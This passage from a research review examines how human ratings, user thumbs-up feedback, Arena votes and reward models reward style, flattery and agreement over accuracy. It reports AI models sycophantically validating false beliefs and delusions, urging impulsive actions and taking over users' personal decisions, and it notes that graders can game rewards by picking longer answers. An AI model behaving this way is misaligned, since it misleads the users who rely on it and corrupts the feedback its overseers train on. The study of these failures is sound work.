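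In another of Hsee's experiments, students judged CD players by their distortion, a figure that meant little to most of them, and by how many discs they held. Preferences again reversed between joint and separate judgements, but the reversal disappeared when Hsee told students the best and worst distortion figures on the market. Showing raters the safe range for a dose might help in the same way.

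Evidence from ratings of AI answers doesn't settle which theory fits better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected separate scores and side-by-side choices for the same answers. The two methods disagreed on nearly 60% of 500 human comparisons. Most of these disagreements involved a tie under one method, and only about 14% of all comparisons were outright reversals. The paper's summary reports that people scored denser answers higher in isolation but preferred accuracy when comparing, as Hsee's theory would predict. In an example later in the paper, however, raters preferred the denser answer in the comparison, but it lost marks when scored separately for its density and for not following the instructions. In the psychology literature, Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, also considers it an open question whether either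 way of judging is reliable.

### Ratings without a stable preference behind them

Both theories assume that the rater has some preference, even if it rests on the wrong attribute. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they call such answers non-attitudes.

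Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for people who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In about 20% of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 cases the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same, and the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

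A random score for a greeting does little damage, but the results for harm are more worrying. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 raters judged how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

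The more inconsistent raters were also more lenient. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. If the inconsistency were pure noise, it would make the average less precise without making the panel more lenient.

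This may be partly because a rater who gives almost everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so people who see harm everywhere will look more reliable than people who use the whole scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. And a consistent rater can still misjudge the same danger every time. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models, but their result does show that the choice of raters can decide what counts as harmful in the data.

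### Fatigue and time pressure

There is little direct evidence that tired raters rely more on tone, though it seems obvious that they would. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets* is one of the few papers to track the quality of side-by-side labelling over long sessions. It reports that quality declined less with its own labelling method than with plain choices, but it tested each method with only five raters.

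In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), each rater judged 60 pairs of stories, and the median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds across raters. The fastest rater kept a steady pace, and excluding that person changed the overall win rates by at most 1.9 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, but 60 pairs is a small load compared with a full-time job, and a steady pace doesn't prove that the rater was still checking facts at the end.

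Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged strain might push raters towards answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no data from preference raters, and they note that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation. In their hypothetical example, 20% of labels come from strained raters, whose probability of choosing the comforting answer is 15 percentage points higher. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 to the reward margin. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift.

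The number of answers a rater sees at once also matters. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) had people score machine translations one at a time or side by side. Showing two together saved time, and disagreement was lowest with three. Annotators said the most they could handle was between two and four. Translations are easier to compare than chatbot answers, so InstructGPT's raters, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, probably had more than most people can check carefully.

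Asking raters for more detail doesn't have to take much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took only 9% longer than those who only picked the better answer. Raters spend most of their time reading. Looking up a dose is extra work that neither task required, and a rater with a quota has a reason to skip it.

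### When raters are right to care about style

Most pairs of answers don't contain a dangerous error. If both answers give the right dose, a rater should choose the one that is kinder or easier to follow, and a strong preference for it is reasonable. Style can even prevent harm, because a parent reading on a phone at night is more likely to find the warning signs under a heading than in the middle of a paragraph.

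In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had edited. Their preference for the edited versions was most evident in ratings of clarity and excitement. They also found clarity easier to judge than the other qualities, most of which struck them as subjective.

How much style sways raters also varies with the task. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no reliable human preference for longer answers in SciArena, a collection of comparisons between answers to scientific questions. Bansal and colleagues likewise found no noticeable difference in length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the version with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in 57% of 60 verdicts, but the margin of error was about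 13 points, so they may have had no preference. These results weaken the general claim that raters prefer length and formatting to substance, while the evidence that they overlook factual errors is stronger.

Defenders of human ratings can also point out that people judge clear differences in quality reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many comparisons, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some support. Ten participants repeated their choices three days later without seeing their earlier ones, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had first marked "much better" were more stable than those marked "slightly better", so the paper tested its models only on the "much better" choices.

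This is a good argument for recording preference strength, but stability doesn't show what the preference is based on. A rater who finds the curt reply much worse on Monday will probably feel the same on Thursday, but may not have checked the dose on either day.

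## What users approve of and what happens to them afterwards

Users can click the thumbs-up button as soon as an answer arrives, before most of its effects. This weakens the main reason they seem to be better judges than paid raters, that they have to live with the answers to their own questions. A parent who asks about a child's medicine has to give it, and may know by morning whether the answer was any good, but can rate the answer before then.

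### What gets a thumbs-up on Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compares users' approval with signs of harm in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat model. The researchers looked for three kinds of harm, which they call disempowerment. In reality distortion, a user comes away with false beliefs. In value judgement distortion, the model's judgements of right and wrong replace the user's own. In action distortion, a user lets the model make a personal decision, such as what to write to an ex-partner, and then does something that doesn't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what the user did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms.

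Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations where the question didn't arise, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. Over 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard, since a grader that always chose "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

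The first sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the rates of severe potential for distortion of value judgements and of actions at about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, compared with under 1% of those on software. Most often the model agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, and it seldom invented the false belief itself. Such ready agreement is a form of sycophancy, which also covers flattery.

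The approval data come from a second sample of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them overall. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in all three categories, and this pattern was consistent across subjects.

The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its moral verdicts in ways that didn't fit their values. In the December sample, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then come back to write things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings are less informative than they look, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to find these cases. Users who return to complain will naturally click thumbs-down,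 and the sample leaves out those who regret a message but never return.

Approval stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs. In about 50 such cases from the December sample, people had cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. The consequences included financial losses and legal trouble, yet most of these users still believed what the model had confirmed. Harm seems to lower a rating only when the user notices it and connects it with the answer. For example, a parent whose child gets worse after a wrong dose may blame the fever and leave their thumbs-up unchanged.

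Sharma and colleagues point out that users rate a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant model. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. A thumbs-up may only mean that the user asked to be told what to do and was told, which can be a reasonable thing to want.

Timing probably explains some of the gap as well. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with potential for disempowerment became more common over the same period. If these conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onward as before, and users rated them the same as other conversations in the same month, their thumbs-up rate would still be about 80.7%, nearly a percentage point above the average.

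Another analysis in the paper has the same weakness. In months when mental health made up a larger share of rated conversations, more of those conversations showed potential for disempowerment, with a correlation of 0.92. But any two quantities that rise over 14 months will correlate strongly. Sharma and colleagues accept that this result can't separate users' preferences from other causes.

### Flattery in a controlled experiment

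Testing whether people approve of flattery itself requires assigning it at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit's voters had decided that the person asking had behaved badly. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chat model set up either to take their side or not to.

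Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table gives the effect of the flattering version in points:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
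| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the 2025 preprint of the same name, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that participants also rated the flattering version's quality about 9% higher, both in the live chat and in the first imagined dispute. In the live chat, the difference was 0.46 points (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. So the replies that left people less willing to apologise got better ratings, and this time users' tastes in conversation topics can't explain the difference.

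The first experiment also tested flattery separately from friendliness. Each reply came in a warm, human-sounding version and a neutral, machine-like one, and the wording made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Those responses depended on whether the reply endorsed what they had done. In this case, a developer would probably not fix the problem by making the model sound colder.

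Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings are more like a thumbs-up than a choice between two answers. A side-by-side comparison might have produced different ratings. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, and this omission is easy to miss in a single reply. Hsee's work on joint and separate judgement suggests that people would notice it more readily if they saw both replies, though they might still prefer the one that took their side.

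The harm in the live chat is also uncertain. The researchers measured only what people intended to do. Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The imagined disputes had at least been judged, but only by Reddit users.

Flattery of this kind was common in the 11 models the researchers tested, which included GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 family. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 forum posts where voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Newer models may do this less. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

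### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

Someone who wrongly feels in the right may lose a friendship. Bad medical advice can do more harm, and medical experts can identify the wrong answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer them too. One person had asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained the usual treatment. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed".

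Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. By the study's definition, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low. The researchers then drew up a set of 30 answers from doctors, 30 accurate ones from GPT-3 and 30 inaccurate ones from GPT-3, and showed each participant ten at random. In the first of three experiments, each with 100 people, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time.

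In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source. The last four rows are averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Doctors | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer valid? (share saying yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Is it trustworthy? | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Is it complete and satisfying? | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would you follow the advice? | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
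| Would you then seek medical attention? | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate ones slightly below the accurate ones, but the difference in trust was only 0.2 points. Similarly, Wu and Aji found that crowdworkers rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

The row about following the advice matters most for stakes, because stakes depend on the chance that someone acts on an error. In this study, participants' willingness to follow the advice hardly depended on its accuracy, and the differences in that row weren't statistically significant. However, many participants said they would also seek medical attention, which would catch some of the errors.

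The comparison with doctors is less damning than it sounds. Participants' lower trust may partly be a fair response to poor explanations, since HealthTap's doctors often wrote in a hurry and participants found their answers harder to understand. The "low accuracy" category was also broad enough to include an answer that one physician called accurate, three called "maybe" and none called wrong.

The physicians who made these judgements also knew that the answers came from an AI. Three of the four rated the AI answers significantly lower than doctors' answers, whereas other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers in the inaccurate group may therefore have been more accurate than their label implies, in which case the table overstates how readily participants believed inaccurate answers.

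The study is also limited because it used GPT-3, which is now an old model, and because participants only imagined being the patient. A parent with a feverish child has more reason to check a dose than someone filling in a survey, but also less time. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to apply to newer models. This is plausible for errors that remain in fluent answers, but newer models make fewer of them.

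### How Arena adjusts votes for style

Users also vote on answers to their own questions at Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In August 2024 the group that ran the site tried to work out how much of a model's rank came from style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

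Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The regression estimates the strengths and the effects together, so a model whose answers win partly because they are long gets less credit for those wins. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

LMSYS measures each difference between two answers as a proportion of their total. For length, it subtracts B's length from A's, divides by the sum of the two, and normalizes the result. Before normalization, a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) gives 0.02 if the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 if they are 40 and 20.

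The following year, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone. A language model sorted the tone of each model's replies into five classes, ignoring what the user had written. The coefficients from the two analyses are:

| Feature | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
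| Emoji | | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | | −0.003 |

Length has the largest effect on which answer wins. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after normalization, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56% of the time, while an answer with one unit more of lists wins 50.8% of the time. Formatting looks more important if the regression leaves out length. The coefficient for lists then rises from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient includes part of the effect of length.

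These effects were large enough to reorder the 2024 leaderboard. The table shows ranks before and after the adjustment for length and formatting, first for all prompts and then for a subset of hard ones:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
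| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Changes in rank somewhat exaggerate the changes in score. Five models had tied for sixth place before the adjustment, and when scores are that close, a small change can move a model past several others. Still, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading ones. The 2025 adjustment for tone and emoji lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

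Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so they don't measure how much a more positive tone would have helped the same answer. But very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to requests such as "Roast me", where the user has asked for insults and a polite reply is worse.

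None of this shows that voters chose wrong answers. Suppose that in half of all votes the two answers are equally correct, and voters pick the longer one 62% of the time. In the other half, only one answer is correct, voters always pick it, and it is the longer one half the time. The longer answer then wins 56% of all votes, as in the regression, even though nobody voted for a wrong answer. Finding out how often voters choose wrong answers would require checking the answers.

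Longer answers can also be better. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression may then attribute part of a model's real strength to style and lower its score. LMSYS calls its analysis observational for this reason and said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could vary length while keeping the content fixed. Until then, the adjusted ranking is useful alongside the original, but it doesn't rank models by accuracy.

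### What happens when developers train on approval

Users' approval can do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because training teaches the model to give the answers users reward. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model at Anthropic favoured disempowering answers, as users seemed to. The reward model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it reflected more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

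The test used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. Claude Opus 4.5 generated 3,600 synthetic conversations that ended with a tempting request, such as a plea to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably led a model instructed to validate users and give them orders to produce disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged which ones were disempowering.

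As N rose, the share of disempowering answers among the winning answers stayed roughly the same, so the reward model neither favoured nor penalised them much overall. This is better than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it also means that training against this reward model wouldn't reliably remove the behaviour.

In some cases the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that Opus had marked as disempowering. One user, tired and hungry with a report due, asked the model to "just decide for me". Both answers advised eating first and then going back to the report. The one that gave orders scored 0.838, and the one that left the decision to the user scored −0.139. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this margin would give the first a 73% chance of being chosen. Many people would agree with that choice, and it could do little harm.

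The prompts also covered paranoia and conspiracy theories, where agreement could be dangerous. A reward model that gave high scores to brisk advice about lunch and low scores to support for delusions could produce the same flat average as one with no preference. Grading by severity would have distinguished the two models.

Sharma and colleagues say their grader was noisy. It sometimes rated two answers differently when they had no apparent difference, or when they gave identical advice and only one added a phrase like "you know best". They warn that the true effect may be smaller than they measured. For comparison, they also plotted two artificial reward models, one that always chose answers the grader rated as disempowering and one that always chose against them. Because both models relied on the grader's ratings, their results would have diverged even if those ratings were random.

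In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

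The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks users' feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

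OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several changes made at once. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, and the company doesn't say how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also defends these ratings, arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The Claude data fit this defence, since ratings fell where users had come to regret an outcome. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because it can come from a user who hasn't yet found out that something went wrong.

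OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to release the model. Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and several were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now calls wrong. It has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

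In this case, a complaint about tone turned out to be the best warning available. The testers presumably noticed the flattery as a problem of tone before anyone identified it as a risk to users.

An A/B test is also poorly suited to finding rare harms. Suppose an update leads one user in 100,000 to do something disastrous. A test with 10,000 users would probably include no such case, but it would provide plenty of data on how many people liked the new version. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had reached all of them, about 5,000 would have done something disastrous.

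## What reward models and AI graders learn from these ratings

A reward model can score a wrong answer almost as high as the right one, and higher if the wrong answer is longer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows this with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. An open reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, which said the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", a different phenomenon, made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

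The closing phrase raised the score 19 times as much as the correct term did. The long wrong answer scores only 0.18 higher than the correct one, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 54% chance that a rater would prefer it. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of the three answers will always keep the long wrong one.

### A grid of style against substance

One example proves little, so the benchmark covers more than a thousand prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, and each of these comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons:

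| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Right, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

In a hard comparison, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored content and always favoured the more elaborate answer would get all of the easy comparisons right, none of the hard ones, and about half of the normal ones by guessing.

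Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the best average got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. On hard comparisons in maths and code, it got only about 30% right. Because the answers differ so much in style (concise chat answers average 40 tokens and those with Markdown more than 400), the benchmark is more of a stress test than an estimate of how often reward models err on ordinary pairs.

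A bias toward plain answers can also produce a good score on hard comparisons. A model called SOLAR got 69.4% of the hard comparisons right but only 57.5% of the easy ones. Similarly, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections for style bias raised scores on the hard comparisons but consistently lowered them on the easy ones. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the opposite bias, toward plain answers.

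The same top model scores much higher on safety prompts, averaging 95.7%. But these prompts mostly test whether a reward model can tell a refusal from compliance, for example when someone asks how to make a bomb, and those two responses look very different. A tenfold dose in a friendly answer is closer to the cat example, where one term is wrong and the rest reads well. The benchmark also counts every wrong answer equally, so it can't show whether reward models penalise severe errors more than trivial ones.

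The source of the ratings also mattered. In one comparison, four reward models each learned from 60,000 pairs. The one trained on choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers averaged 60.1% on RM-Bench, and the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes averaged 52.2%, barely above chance. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap.

### What changed in 2025

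By mid-2025, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters could get 93.5% of the hard comparisons right. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss but changed the data. They started with 40 million public preference pairs and had raters recheck a small share under strict rules. Raters had to use a search engine for factual claims and get a language model to run any code. Language models then labelled far more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

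Liu and colleagues tested how much the rules contributed. A starting reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Rechecking by raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Giving raters notes on the task and on what a good answer needs raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full rules, including search and other tools, raised it to 3.2. The test covered only the first of eight rounds of data collection, so it doesn't show how much of the 93.5% came from checking.

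The table compares RM-Bench scores. It includes a reward model from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which used an older dataset from 2024:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the 2024 data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
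| The same, plus pairs with reversed labels | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

For the last row, Liu and colleagues went back to pairs they had discarded and swapped the chosen and rejected answers where their checks favoured the rejected one. Scores rose, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. Scores also depend on the base model, since the same 26 million checked pairs produced 70.1% with one base model and 86.5% with another of the same size.

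### Agreement with the user

RM-Bench doesn't test what happens when the user already believes something false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the origins of flattery in the ratings themselves. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

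$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also won more often, other things being equal, so the preferences for truth and agreement conflict when the user's belief is false.

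Sharma and colleagues tested that case with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That result is less serious than it sounds, because a bare correction could be as uninformative as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." Corrections that included an explanation usually scored above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

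Crowdworkers without internet access compared the false answers with the corrections that included explanations. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the people who held the false beliefs, so their mistakes came from being persuaded rather than flattered. The false answers were unusually persuasive because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

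Sharma and colleagues also used Claude 2's reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to flatter. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a flattering answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so only about 25% of the time, when the sample contained no truthful answer. So about half the time, the reward model picked a flattering answer even though a truthful one was available.

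More recent work suggests that a preference for agreement is far from universal among raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three datasets agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness, and much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

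They also split the pairs by stakes, meaning how consequential the user's claim was. This is closer to severity, because it leaves out the chance that anyone acts on the claim:

| Dataset | Gap at low stakes | Gap at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7.8 | 16.3 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| Community Alignment | 1.0 | 1.8 |

In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement doubled when the stakes were higher. Where users made false claims about morals or relationships, the gap reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was slightly negative in Community Alignment. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, nearly stopped favouring agreement at high stakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference partly reflects what each project asked people to do. Arena voters may pick whatever they like, while paid raters only imagine having asked the question. The datasets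 also contain different questions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, but it is evidence against the idea that people in general reward agreement more when the stakes are higher.

### Biases that survive in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that gets 86.5% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons right. They used questions with known answers and changed one thing at a time.

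One change was to begin an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained such a phrase and the wrong one didn't. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the one without the phrase higher. A cautious "I think it's 180 mg, but check the leaflet" is therefore at a disadvantage against a confident "It's 1,800 mg". Hesitant wording similarly misled the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

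Another test added the user's own guess to the question. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right without a guess, so endorsing a wrong guess was clearly a mistake. The models endorsed between 24% of wrong guesses, for a Skywork model, and 63%, for an older model. Another Skywork model, the one with the good RM-Bench score, endorsed 31%.

The older model favoured long answers to school maths problems, as expected, but several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias towards long answers.

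Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared the reward model's internal activations for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers. They then removed the part of each activation that lies along the direction of the average difference, which made the score less sensitive to hedging. The same method worked for length and for the position of an answer in a list, with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It failed for agreement with the user. Reducing support for users' wrong guesses also reduced support for their right ones, or caused other problems, apparently because the model represents harmful and helpful agreement similarly.

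*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a different set of five reward models. Each computes a score as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the model's internal summary of the answer and $w$ holds the weights that turn $h$ into a number. The method finds the direction in which $h$ changes with an attribute such as length or confidence, and reduces the weight on that direction. This raised the average on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%, still far below the best Skywork model.

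The more telling test used Arena votes in which people had preferred an answer despite its style. The unedited reward models matched the voters' choices in only 20% to 51% of these pairs, depending on the model. Reward models can therefore give style more weight than the people whose preferences they are meant to predict. This is statistically plausible because style is easy to detect and usually goes with winning, while a voter may have overridden it because of a single wrong fact. After editing, average agreement rose from about 33% to 51%.

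### AI graders

Unlike an ordinary reward model, an AI grader can write out its reasoning before it decides, which helps most when it can work out the answer itself. Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported scores on pairs of answers to difficult questions, where one answer in each pair was wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, picked the right answer in all the coding pairs when it reasoned at length, but in only 67.5% of the pairs that tested knowledge. Checking whether a dose is correct depends mostly on knowledge, unless the grader can look it up.

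In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a grader to list the differences between two answers before judging them. It marks each difference as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as length, and builds a rubric from the material ones. The grader earned a reward only if it picked the right answer, and the reward was larger when its listed differences better matched verified ones. If the reward depended only on the pick, a grader could choose the right answer because it was longer and then invent an acceptable reason.

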